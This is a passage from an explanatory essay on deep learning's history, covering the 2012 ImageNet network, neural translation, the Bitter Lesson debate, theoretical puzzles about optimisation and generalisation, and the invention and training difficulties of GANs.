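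The audience's doubts about other tasks were sensible, but the contest had already produced some evidence against them. In a second event, programs had to mark where the object was as well as name it. SuperVision failed on 33.5% of the pictures, and Oxford, the runner-up, on 50.0%. Others asked whether anyone else could reproduce the result, and whether gradient descent would keep finding good weights without a guarantee that it would. Many sceptics went back to their laboratories to find out. Within a year or two, Ross Girshick and colleagues had adapted the network to set a record on an older test of object detection, and students and company engineers were training similar networks reliably.

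Most of the field then switched to deep networks, a quick change for a community that had spent about ten years refining its own methods. Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students had formed. By 2015, deeper networks had cut the error rate by another factor of three.

### What was old and what was new

LeCun's reported answer was an exaggeration, but the basic design was old. Fukushima proposed a network with a similar layered structure in 1980, and LeCun had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation by 1989. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. The 2012 network had one more layer but a thousand times as many weights.

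Vinod Nair and Hinton had promoted rectified linear units only in 2010, and Hinton's group introduced dropout in the year of the contest. The team also measured how some smaller refinements affected top-5 error. Rescaling the activity of neighbouring units reduced it by 1.2 points, and overlapping the regions that certain layers summarise reduced it by 0.3. Using the second graphics card to double the number of filters in most convolutional layers reduced it by another 1.2. These reductions total less than three points, compared with a lead of nearly ten, although such effects don't simply add up.

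The larger changes were in data and computing power. Krizhevsky and colleagues call Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient", and say that in the 1980s deep networks had lacked both labelled examples and computation. But the rival teams in 2012 had the same 1.2 million pictures and still had error rates of 26% or more, so the data alone can't explain the result. The network made better use of the examples because all its layers learned from them, whereas the rivals' descriptors were designed by hand and stayed fixed. Graphics processors made it possible to train such a network in a week. Rectified linear units helped at that scale by speeding up training, and dropout helped by limiting overfitting.

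This partly excuses the doubters. They were right that the deep networks of the 1990s didn't work well on large pictures, and no one could have run the 2012 experiment then because the necessary chips and photographs weren't available. But they mistook a shortage of data and computation for a flaw in the method.

The method also turned out simpler than some of its supporters expected. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought pre-training on unlabelled pictures would help, but they left it out to keep their experiments simple and still won.

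### Machine translation

Translation followed soon after. The standard systems, called phrase-based, stored millions of short phrases with their translations and searched for the best way to combine them. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google used one network to turn an English sentence into a list of numbers and a second to write a French sentence from that list, word by word. The networks' main component, a unit that can hold information over many steps, dated from 1997.

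BLEU scores a machine translation by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human translation. On a public English-to-French test, a combination of five neural networks scored 34.8, while a phrase-based system scored 33.3. The networks did not yet beat the best published result, 37.0, but they came remarkably close for a first attempt with no stored phrases or grammar rules.

The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention. It lets the writing network use every word of the original instead of relying on a single list of numbers for the whole sentence. Google's researchers built a much larger system with attention, and in 2016 they reported that it made 60% fewer errors on average than the company's phrase-based system. Human raters had compared the two on simple, isolated sentences, which are easier to translate than most real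 text. Google was confident enough in the result to start moving its public translation service to neural networks that year.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, thinks such cases form a pattern that runs through seventy years of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that make use of more computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. He says the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers plan their projects as if it were constant. With a fixed amount of computation, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first and is satisfying to do, but later it stops helping and can make the program less suited to using more computation. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach,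 large-scale search or learning.

Sutton's first example is chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened twice in speech recognition. In a 1970s competition, hidden Markov models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. Sutton concludes that programs modelled on researchers' ideas about their own thinking eventually lose out.

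The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson*, in which he argues that human ingenuity hasn't gone away but has only moved elsewhere. People design the convolutional layers so that a network can recognise an object anywhere in a picture. They also choose the rest of the network's structure and the training procedure, and they label the data. Brooks adds that networks lack some abilities unless people build them in. For example, one network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a speed limit sign, a mistake he says no person would make, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

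The 2012 network supports Brooks on convolution. Sharing weights reduced the first layer from 44 billion weights to about 35,000, and without that human design the team could not have trained the network on two gaming cards. ImageNet also depended on human work, since Li's team had three paid workers look at each of its 14 million pictures. Sutton, however, allows for convolution in his essay, and his claim is about which kind of human knowledge lasts. The general idea that objects can appear anywhere in a picture was useful in 1989 and still useful in 2012, whereas the network replaced detailed descriptors such as SIFT, which had taken far more expertise to develop.

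Brooks also objected to the cost. He warned that only very large companies could pay to train the biggest networks, that chips were improving more slowly, and that this was "not a sustainable model" for further progress. He was right about who would pay, since the model that set the MATH record in 2022 belonged to Google. But that record came three years after his warning, so the approach was still producing progress.

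Sutton's lesson is an incomplete guide to prediction. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that scale has kept winning, but in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* he asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply, and neither he nor Sutton answers that question. The lesson also gives no dates, so a vision researcher who had accepted it in 1995 would have known to choose learning, but not that it would take seventeen years to succeed.

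## Why did theory suggest that large neural networks could not work?

Researchers who avoided large neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s had two theoretical reasons. Gradient descent might get stuck at poor weights, and a network with more weights than training examples should overfit. The mathematics behind both objections was correct, but large networks trained well and made good predictions. Theorists still disagree about how much of this they can explain.

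### Getting stuck

The error of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. On a bowl, gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the lowest value from any starting point, but on other functions it may not. Suppose the error for a single weight *w* is *w*⁴ − 2*w*² + 0.5*w* + 2, which has two dips. If *w* starts at 2, gradient descent with small steps stops near *w* = 0.93, where the error is 1.48. This is a local minimum, where the slope is zero, so further updates change nothing. The global minimum, near *w* = −1.06, has an error of 0.49.

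Hidden units almost always make the error non-convex. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so if the original weights were the best possible, the new ones are equally good. If the error were convex, the average of the old and new weights would be just as good. But in that average the two units are identical, so the network can compute only what it could with one fewer hidden unit, and its error is usually higher.

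Practical experience seemed to confirm the worry. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recall in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s trained unreliably, which partly explains why the field moved to convex methods such as the support vector machine. But Terrence Sejnowski, who with Hinton invented an early method for training hidden units, recalls in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that training in those years rarely got trapped in local minima. Instead, the error hardly changed for long stretches and then dropped sharply.

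The two accounts may describe different procedures. Choromanska and colleagues say the trouble was worst when each update used the whole training set. Sejnowski describes stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time.

### Saddle points

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) proposed an explanation for these long stretches. They argued that a network with many weights has few bad local minima but a vast number of saddle points. At a saddle point the slope is zero, but the error rises in some directions and falls in others, as height does on a mountain pass.

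At a point where the slope is zero, the error can curve up or down in each direction, and the point is a local minimum only if the error curves up in all of them. As a rough estimate, if up and down were equally likely and the directions independent, the chance of a local minimum would be one in four for two weights, about one in a thousand for ten, and about one in 10³⁰ for a hundred. Physicists had studied a more realistic case, smooth random functions of many variables, in which the balance between upward and downward curves depends on how high the error is. When the error is high, it curves down in many directions at such points, and it curves up in all of them only when it is already close to its lowest value. So the local minima that do exist are nearly as good as the global one.

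A neural network's error is not a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, using shrunken pictures. They searched for points with zero slope and found that, as predicted, points with higher error had a larger share of directions leading down. The exact spread of curvatures didn't match the theory. Many curvatures were close to zero, which means that the surroundings are nearly flat and gradient descent crosses them slowly. To someone watching the error, training seems stuck. Dauphin and colleagues regarded saddle points as a severe problem and proposed a new training method to escape them.

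Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive a similar result for networks with several layers. They showed that the error of a simplified network has the same mathematical form as the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions. In a large spin glass, the low-lying minima sit in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and the number of minima outside the band shrinks exponentially as the system grows. In a small one, a search has a real chance of ending in a bad minimum. This would explain why small networks had been unreliable and large ones were not. They also argued that searching for the global minimum is pointless, because a network at that minimum often overfits.

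Their derivation needs assumptions they call "possibly unrealistic". A path is a chain of connections from one input to the output. In a real network, many paths start from the same input, but the simplified network gives each path its own independent random input. It also assumes that most weights are redundant, that the distinct ones are spread evenly over the network, and that the sum of their squares is fixed. The most drastic assumption is that every path is equally likely to be active, whatever the input. The average output is then a weighted sum of the inputs, which can't compute even exclusive-or.

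In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the approach beyond rectified linear units and reported strengths and weaknesses. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent researchers have stopped trying to derive an exact link and instead use spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

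Later experiments on real networks are more convincing than the analogy. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes 2018 work in which researchers trained networks separately from different random weights. They expected each network to sit in its own isolated dip, but found simple curves from one set of weights to another along which the training error stayed close to zero. This abundance of good solutions, which Sejnowski calls "a haystack of needles", included networks along the same curve that made different predictions on new pictures.

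### A bound with numbers in it

The overfitting objection came from statistical learning theory, which provides upper limits, called generalisation bounds, on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

A standard bound takes three steps. Fix one model before looking at the data, and test it on *n* independent examples. The probability that its true error rate exceeds its measured one by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). Now let the training procedure choose among *M* models. The probability that at least one of them is misleading by more than ε is at most *M* times as large. Setting that probability to a small value δ and solving for ε gives:

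true error ≤ training error + √[(ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all *M* models at once, and therefore for whichever one the training procedure picks.

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, δ is 5%, and the computer stores each weight in 32 bits. A model with ten weights has 2³²⁰ possible settings, and the bound puts its true error at most 4.7 percentage points above its training error, which is a useful guarantee. With a thousand weights, the margin grows to 47 points. A modest image network with 1,649,402 weights has 2 to the power of 52.8 million settings, so ln *M* is about 36.6 million and the margin is 1,913 points. This guarantees nothing about the network's accuracy, because an error rate can never exceed 100%. Cutting the margin to ten points would take about 1.8 billion training pictures.

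More refined bounds replace ln *M* with other measures of how flexibly a class of models can fit data, but the usual measures also grow with network size. Sejnowski notes that even the tiny networks of the 1980s had far more weights than the theorems could handle, yet generalised surprisingly well. Most statisticians took the theory as support for the practical rule that a model fitting its training data perfectly has probably overfitted.

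### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that rule directly. (This Bengio is Samy, Yoshua's brother.) They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and trained several networks on it without the usual precautions against overfitting. Then they gave every training picture a random label and trained the same networks again. With the true labels, all the networks classified every training picture correctly. The other results were:

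| Network | Weights | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

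The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, but on new pictures they did no better than guessing, which gives 10%. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels, and the team did not have to change any settings. On ImageNet, a larger network memorised 95% of about a million random labels from a thousand categories.

The success of training on random labels ruled out one defence of the classical theory, which was that gradient descent might reach only a small part of the set of possible networks, making the number that matters much smaller than *M*. As the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, training on random labels should have failed if the reachable part were small.

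The usual precautions did not explain the good results either. Varying the pictures and penalising large weights raised Inception's test accuracy from 86% to 89%, so the network did well even without them. The design of the network mattered much more. The network with three plain hidden layers had slightly more weights than Inception and fitted the true training labels equally well, but it misclassified nearly half of the new pictures.

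### Double descent

The textbook picture of overfitting is a U-shaped curve. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, because it captures more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it also fits random quirks of the training data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) enlarged their models beyond the size needed to fit every training example. The error peaked at about that size and then fell again, often below the lowest point of the U, a pattern they named double descent.

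Their clearest example is a model that computes fixed random features of a picture and learns only how to weight them. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits. With 10,000 features, it could only just fit all the examples, and its predictions on new digits were worthless. With more features its predictions became much better, and a version with infinitely many features did best. An ordinary network with one hidden layer behaved similarly. When it was trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, its error on new digits peaked at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units.

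The peak occurs because a model that can only just fit the data has essentially one way to do so. Matching every random quirk in the examples requires very large weights, and the model's predictions swing wildly between those examples. A larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, including some with small weights and smooth predictions. In the random-feature experiments, Belkin and colleagues chose the solution with the smallest weights. For ordinary networks, they could only conjecture that gradient descent tends to find similar solutions.

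Double descent probably doesn't explain the 2012 ImageNet victory. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet exactly may take about a billion weights, and the winning network had 60 million. Their estimate looks too high, since the network that memorised a million random labels had far fewer than a billion weights. But the 2012 network overfitted substantially until its designers added dropout, as classical theory would predict.

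The second descent was also an old finding. Wilson traces it to a 1989 paper by Manfred Opper and colleagues, and notes that LeCun and colleagues presented it in 1991, a year before the support vector machine appeared. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked it because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, or used precautions against overfitting that flatten the peak.

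### Is deep learning mysterious?

Wilson thinks the puzzle has been exaggerated. He argues that other models behave the same way and that decades-old theory can explain this behaviour. His simplest example is a polynomial with powers up to 150, trained with a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a line, the polynomial doesn't overfit them. It gives almost a straight line, because that fits the data with the smallest penalty. Yet the same polynomial can memorise any data, and if they are pure noise, it uses the high powers to fit them perfectly.

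The bound that gave 1,913% treats all *M* models alike. A more general version lets the theorist assign each model *h* a share *P*(*h*) of the probability before seeing the data, and replaces ln *M* with ln(1/*P*(*h*)). The theorist can give larger shares to models that a computer can store in a shorter file. The bound is then small for any trained network that compresses well, however many other networks the training procedure might have produced. But with 50,000 examples, guaranteeing a margin of ten percentage points requires compressing the network to about 1,400 bits, or roughly one bit for every 1,200 weights of the Inception network.

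Researchers have obtained useful guarantees with a related but sharper bound, called PAC-Bayes. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy found that such bounds were informative for a network trained on true digit labels and useless for one trained on random labels, two cases that the classical measures did not distinguish. In 2022 a group that included Wilson proved, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights would get at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong.

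Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds leave the main question open. A bound is small only if some highly compressible network fits the data, and the theorem does not imply that such a network exists for photographs. Simplicity also depends on the language of description, although calling compressible networks "simple" makes the preference for them sound like Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest adequate explanation. The formula sin(*ax*) has only one adjustable number, yet varying *a* can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. They therefore consider the preference for simple networks a substantial assumption about the data that still needs a justification.

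Wilson is right that explaining a trained network's success doesn't require a new kind of theorem. But his guarantee applies only once someone has trained the network and found that it can be compressed. A researcher in 2000 who knew the general bound would still have had no way to predict the result on ImageNet.

Researchers also disagree about why neural networks tend to find solutions that generalise well. Zhang and colleagues proved that for linear models, stochastic gradient descent picks the solution with the smallest weights, and suggested looking for a similar effect in deep networks. Wilson doubts that this effect is essential. He cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights repeatedly until a network fit the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. This method is impractical for large problems, but the results suggest that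 solutions that generalise well outnumber the bad ones. Wilson believes that their share grows with the size of the network, and calls the reason a "fascinating open question".

### What theorists can explain now

In their survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues (2026) call current understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They expect progress to come from a physics-like theory that predicts average behaviour instead of guaranteeing the worst case.

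Theorists can point to some successes. The step size that works best for a small network is normally wrong for a larger one, so engineers would have to search again at great expense. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to rescale a network's settings as its layers get wider, so that engineers can tune the step size on a small network and reuse it on a large one. But the derivation assumes infinitely wide layers and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

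Simon and colleagues broadly accept the usual answers to the two old objections: networks tend to learn simple functions that generalise well, and having very many weights makes training easy. But nobody has shown how training a real network produces these effects. They expect the explanation to depend on features of natural data, since no method can learn from completely arbitrary data. Word frequencies, for example, follow the same kind of mathematical law in many languages, and many classes of images and sounds share statistical patterns. Theorists still lack a good description of such data, so they can't predict which problems will suit a neural network.

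### No guarantee is not a forecast

The classical theorems gave guarantees that covered every possible source of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that such a guarantee requires limited flexibility, but success on a particular source doesn't. Random labels are one possible source. When trained on them, the Inception network made no training errors but got 90% of the test pictures wrong. No valid bound of this kind could therefore have guaranteed a gap between training and test error of less than about 90 points, even for the true labels, on which the same network got 14% of the test pictures wrong.

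The non-convexity objection had the same gap. Convexity guarantees that gradient descent can find the global minimum, but a non-convex function may still have many good minima that are easy to reach, and a network can work well without finding the best one.

Even Sejnowski, who had seen neural networks work since the 1980s, overstates the theorems when he writes that the networks' results "should not be possible" according to the theory. A standard statistics textbook, quoted by Belkin and colleagues, made the weaker claim that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly". This was a fair summary of experience with smaller models, but not a theorem, and only experiments could show whether it held for larger ones.

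## Why did generative adversarial networks work so quickly, and was the objection to them wrong?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other until one of them produces convincing new examples, usually pictures. Ian Goodfellow, who was finishing his doctorate at the University of Montreal, thought of it during an argument in a bar in 2014. His fellow students objected that training one network was hard enough without training a second inside its training loop. Goodfellow went home, wrote the program in about an hour and got recognisable handwritten digits on the first run.

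Goodfellow got GANs working quickly because he already had most of the code and because digits were an easy test. The students who objected were wrong about the digits, but training two networks at once did prove unreliable on harder tasks, and methods that are easier to train have since overtaken GANs.

### The two networks

A network that produces pictures is harder to train than one that recognises them, because there is no single right answer to compare its output with. Suppose a pixel in the next frame of a video is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A network that minimises squared error will output 0.5, because grey has an average squared error of 0.25, while black and white each average 0.5. In Goodfellow (2017), *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, a network trained this way on a video of a moving head averages over the possible positions, so the eyes blur and the ears practically vanish.

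A GAN uses a second network instead of a fixed error measure. The first network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers *z* into a picture *G*(*z*). The second, the discriminator, takes any picture *x* and outputs *D*(*x*), its estimate of the probability that *x* is a real picture from the training set. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the two to counterfeiters and police. The objective is:

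*V* = average of ln *D*(*x*) over real pictures + average of ln(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over generated ones

Training changes the discriminator's weights to raise *V* and the generator's weights to lower it, so the objective is called minimax. *V* reaches its maximum, 0, when the discriminator outputs 1 for every real picture and 0 for every generated one. For a discriminator that always outputs ½, *V* is 2 ln ½, or about −1.386.

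In each round of training, the program draws a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones, and moves the discriminator's weights one small step in the direction that raises *V*. Then it generates a fresh batch and moves the generator's weights one step in the direction that lowers *V*. Backpropagation finds that direction by working back through the discriminator to calculate how each pixel of the generated picture affects the discriminator's output, then continuing back through the generator to its weights. The generator never receives a real picture, so it learns about the data only through the discriminator.

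### Why the best generator matches the data

For any fixed generator, the best discriminator follows a simple formula. Let *p*_data(*x*) be the probability of a picture *x* in the real data and *p*_g(*x*) its probability among generated pictures. The picture contributes *p*_data ln *D* + *p*_g ln(1 − *D*) to *V*. The slope of this expression is *p*_data/*D* − *p*_g/(1 − *D*), which is zero when

*D*(*x*) = *p*_data(*x*) / (*p*_data(*x*) + *p*_g(*x*))

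So if a picture is four times as common in the data as among the generator's output, the best discriminator outputs 0.8.

As an example, take a dataset with only two possible pictures, A and B, where 80% of the real examples are A and 20% are B. The generator starts by producing each half the time. The best discriminator then outputs 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62, for A, and 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, for B. The objective is

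0.8 ln 0.62 + 0.2 ln 0.29 + 0.5 ln 0.38 + 0.5 ln 0.71 ≈ −1.285

The generator can lower this by producing A more often, since the discriminator gives A a higher probability of being real. If the discriminator readjusts perfectly after each change, the values are:

| Generator's share of A | Best output for A | Best output for B | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | −1.285 |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 | −1.338 |
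| 70% | 0.53 | 0.40 | −1.373 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.386 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 | −1.366 |

The objective is lowest when the generator matches the data exactly. The best discriminator then outputs ½ for both real and generated pictures. This point is the equilibrium because neither network can do better by changing.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the same is true for any data. With the best discriminator, *V* equals −ln 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. In the example it starts at about 0.051, so *V* is −1.386 + 0.101 = −1.285.

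They also proved that training reaches this equilibrium, but only if the discriminator becomes optimal after every change to the generator and the generator's probabilities can change freely. A real program changes the weights of a network instead, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow and colleagues admitted they had no guarantee for real networks, but argued that networks had done well in practice without one. Theory therefore couldn't settle whether the students' objection was right.

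Goodfellow and colleagues also fixed a practical problem. Early in training, generated pictures are so poor that the discriminator may give them a probability *D* of only 0.001 of being real. It computes this probability by squeezing a raw score into the range from 0 to 1. The slope of ln(1 − *D*) with respect to that raw score is −*D*, or −0.001, so the generator hardly learns. They suggested training the generator to raise ln *D* instead. The slope is then 1 − *D*, or 0.999, about a thousand times steeper, and the equilibrium stays the same. Researchers call this version the non-saturating GAN.

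### The argument in the bar

Goodfellow gave his most detailed account of that night to the digital art publication Le Random, in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (November 2025). On 26 May 2014, at a farewell party for him and another student, Razvan Pascanu, some fellow students asked for help with a program to generate photographs. They planned to check whether batches of generated pictures had the right statistics: first the average brightness, then the correlation between every pair of pixels, then the product of every triplet of pixels.

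Goodfellow told them there were too many triplets. In the interview he recalls about a million for a picture of 1,000 pixels, but the number is 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6, or about 166 million, so his argument was stronger than he remembered. Storing one four-byte number per triplet would take about 0.66 gigabytes for a single picture and 66 gigabytes for a batch of a hundred. The graphics cards that had trained the winning ImageNet network two years earlier had 3 gigabytes of memory each.

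Goodfellow suggested having a neural network learn a list of perhaps a thousand features worth checking. This network, which would become the discriminator, would have to keep learning while the generator improved. The students replied that "you can't train a second neural network in the inner loop" of training the first. They were relying on experience, whereas Goodfellow had used simple arithmetic to argue that their plan to use triplets would fail.

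### The trouble with Boltzmann machines

Their experience came from the deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model popular in the Montreal laboratory. Goodfellow, then at Google, explains in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Ian Goodfellow*, that training one involves two simultaneous processes. One raises the probability of real examples, while the other draws samples from the model and lowers their probability.

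Drawing a sample is slow because the program starts from some picture and improves it through many small random changes. To get from a convincing 3 to an 8, it must pass through pictures that look like neither, to which the model assigns very low probability, so it can stay near the 3 for a long time. Meanwhile the weights keep changing, so the samples no longer represent the current model. Goodfellow and others in the laboratory had got the method to work on handwritten digits, but when they tried colour photographs, they couldn't keep the sampling and the weight updates synchronised. Many people expected the discriminator to fall behind the generator in the same way.

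The comparison with Boltzmann machines was reasonable, and Goodfellow and colleagues made it themselves in their 2014 paper. They list as a disadvantage of their method that the discriminator must stay synchronised with the generator, much as a Boltzmann machine's samples must stay up to date.

But a GAN differs from a Boltzmann machine in ways that make this easier. The generator produces a picture in a single pass, so its samples always come from its current version. And the program doesn't have to finish training the discriminator before each change to the generator. If that took a thousand discriminator updates each round, a run of 10,000 rounds would need ten million. Goodfellow and colleagues agreed that this would take far too much computation. They used one discriminator update per round, which keeps the discriminator close to its best as long as the generator changes slowly.

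This explains why training could work, but not why it did. In the Fridman interview, Goodfellow says he still can't name one factor that made GANs succeed with photographs where deep Boltzmann machines failed. He gives some of the credit to the beer, and admits he would probably have raised the students' objection himself if he had had the idea at lunchtime.

### An hour's work and several years' preparation

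Goodfellow reused code from an earlier paper on recognising pictures. He used that paper's network as the discriminator, and he made the generator by copying the network and reversing its order, so that it turned a short list of numbers into a picture. The only new part was a small piece of code that reversed the learning signal and passed it back to the generator.

He also reused the earlier paper's settings, such as the number of layers and the step size. He says this was very lucky, because researchers often have to try dozens of combinations before a new network does anything reasonable. The program produced recognisable digits within two minutes. Getting them from a Boltzmann machine was usually a long struggle, so this easy success convinced him that he had found something different.

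The choice of test also helped. The digits came from MNIST, a collection of small pictures on which networks train very quickly, and in 2014 a good MNIST result was enough to interest other researchers. Goodfellow told Fridman that the idea would have been much harder to prove a few years later, when he would have needed large photographs and much longer training.

The next day Goodfellow emailed the digits to the laboratory and asked who wanted to write a paper. Several people joined at once, and they finished it in two weeks. Bing Xu built the first GAN that generated faces, and Frédéric Bastien rushed to complete a feature the team needed in the laboratory's software. Goodfellow stresses that everyone involved had worked on neural networks and generative modelling for years, and that the ideas behind GANs "clicked in place" that night.

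Press accounts differ slightly from Goodfellow's own. MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018) reports that he "coded into the early hours", while in 2025 he said that he stayed up for only an hour after coming home. Both can be true if he got home around midnight, as Fridman tells it. Goodfellow later worked through a whole night on the paper, and retellings may have merged the two nights. The article also describes the party as a celebration for one student who had just graduated, whereas Goodfellow says it was a farewell for two.

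The central facts are better supported. The 2014 paper thanks the bar, Les Trois Brasseurs, "for stimulating our creativity", and Goodfellow says he still has the email with the first digits. The objection is known only from his recollections, though he is generous in them to the people who turned out to be wrong. People retell the objection because the idea succeeded.

The doubters were Goodfellow's friends and fellow students, not senior researchers dismissing a newcomer. They knew the subject well but were giving a quick opinion over drinks. The senior members of the team, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, who supervised Goodfellow's doctorate, were co-authors of the paper two weeks later.

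### What the first GANs could do

The paper's results were modest. Goodfellow and colleagues tested GANs on MNIST digits, on small grey photographs of faces and on CIFAR-10. They couldn't calculate how probable the test pictures were under their model, so they estimated it. They placed a small bell curve around each generated picture and measured how well these curves covered the test pictures. Higher scores are better:

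| Model | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 | 1,909 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 | 2,110 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 | 1,890 |
| GAN | 225 | 2,057 |

The GAN ranked first on digits and second on faces, but Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the estimate behind these rankings works poorly for data with many dimensions. They claimed only that their pictures were "at least competitive" with those of the better existing models, and Goodfellow later told Fridman that the samples look terrible today. Still, the digits and faces were recognisable, which refuted the students' prediction that training wouldn't converge to anything useful. No one could make out an object in the CIFAR-10 pictures, so the test on colour photographs, where the Boltzmann machines had failed, was still inconclusive.

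### Who had the idea first?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the memory unit used in early neural translation systems, says the idea behind GANs was his. In 1990 he described a pair of networks in which one learned to predict the results of the other's actions, and the other learned to make those predictions fail. He considers GANs a special case of this scheme, but Goodfellow disagrees. Schmidhuber designed his version to make a program explore its surroundings, and it had no real examples to imitate.

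Some earlier methods were also closer to GANs. Noise-contrastive estimation, published in 2010, trains a model to tell data from random noise using essentially the same objective as GANs, but the noise stays fixed and nothing learns to imitate the data. Goodfellow acknowledges that, before his paper appeared, another group had the idea of training one network to fool another. That group used it to help a recognition program handle pictures from an unfamiliar source.

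### From digits to faces

Progress over the following year was slow. Goodfellow recalls some immediate interest, but he thinks the first serious follow-up was LAPGAN, which Emily Denton, Soumith Chintala and colleagues at Facebook published about a year later. LAPGAN used several GANs in sequence. The first produced a tiny picture, and each of the others enlarged it and added finer detail. The system produced good high-resolution pictures but was complicated.

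DCGAN, which Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Chintala released in November 2015, did the same with a single generator. It combined convolutional layers with batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range during training. Most later GANs followed this design. When trained only on pictures of bedrooms, DCGAN produced convincing new ones. Some patterns in its random input numbers also corresponded to visible features, such as glasses. Radford and his colleagues took the numbers for a man with glasses, subtracted those for a man without glasses and added those for a woman without glasses. From the result, the generator produced a picture of a woman with glasses.

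When Goodfellow gave his tutorial in December 2016, generative models still couldn't handle the full variety of ImageNet, so he had to use real photographs to show what an ideal model would produce. Then results improved quickly. In 2017 researchers at Nvidia trained a GAN on photographs of celebrities and got realistic portraits of people who don't exist. Their method, progressive growing, starts with tiny pictures and adds layers for finer detail as training goes on. Nvidia's next design, StyleGAN, generated the faces on Philip Wang's 2019 website This Person Does Not Exist. DeepMind's BigGAN could generate pictures in all the ImageNet categories.

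These networks far surpassed anything the laboratory had achieved with Boltzmann machines. Yann LeCun called GANs "the coolest idea in deep learning in the last 20 years", according to MIT Technology Review. In 2024 NeurIPS, which had published the first GAN paper, gave it a Test of Time award (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, 2024). By then other papers had cited it more than 85,000 times, according to CIFAR's *Canadian research on full display at NeurIPS 2024 conference* (2024).

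Goodfellow underestimated GANs too. While writing the paper, he told his girlfriend that it would be bigger than Maxout, his most successful earlier work. But he expected GANs to be popular for only about a year, and was surprised when they stayed popular for at least five.

### Why training often failed

In his 2016 tutorial, Goodfellow wrote that the largest problem facing GANs was that training can fail to converge. Ordinary gradient descent usually makes steady progress, but in a GAN a step that helps one network can undo the other's progress.

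A simple game shows the effect. One player chooses *x* to make the product *xy* as small as possible, and the other chooses *y* to make it as large as possible. The equilibrium is *x* = 0, *y* = 0. With a step size of 0.1, each update subtracts 0.1*y* from *x* and adds 0.1*x* to *y*. Starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the players circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it, even though both follow their own slope correctly at every step. After 100 updates, their distance from the equilibrium has grown from 1 to about 1.64.

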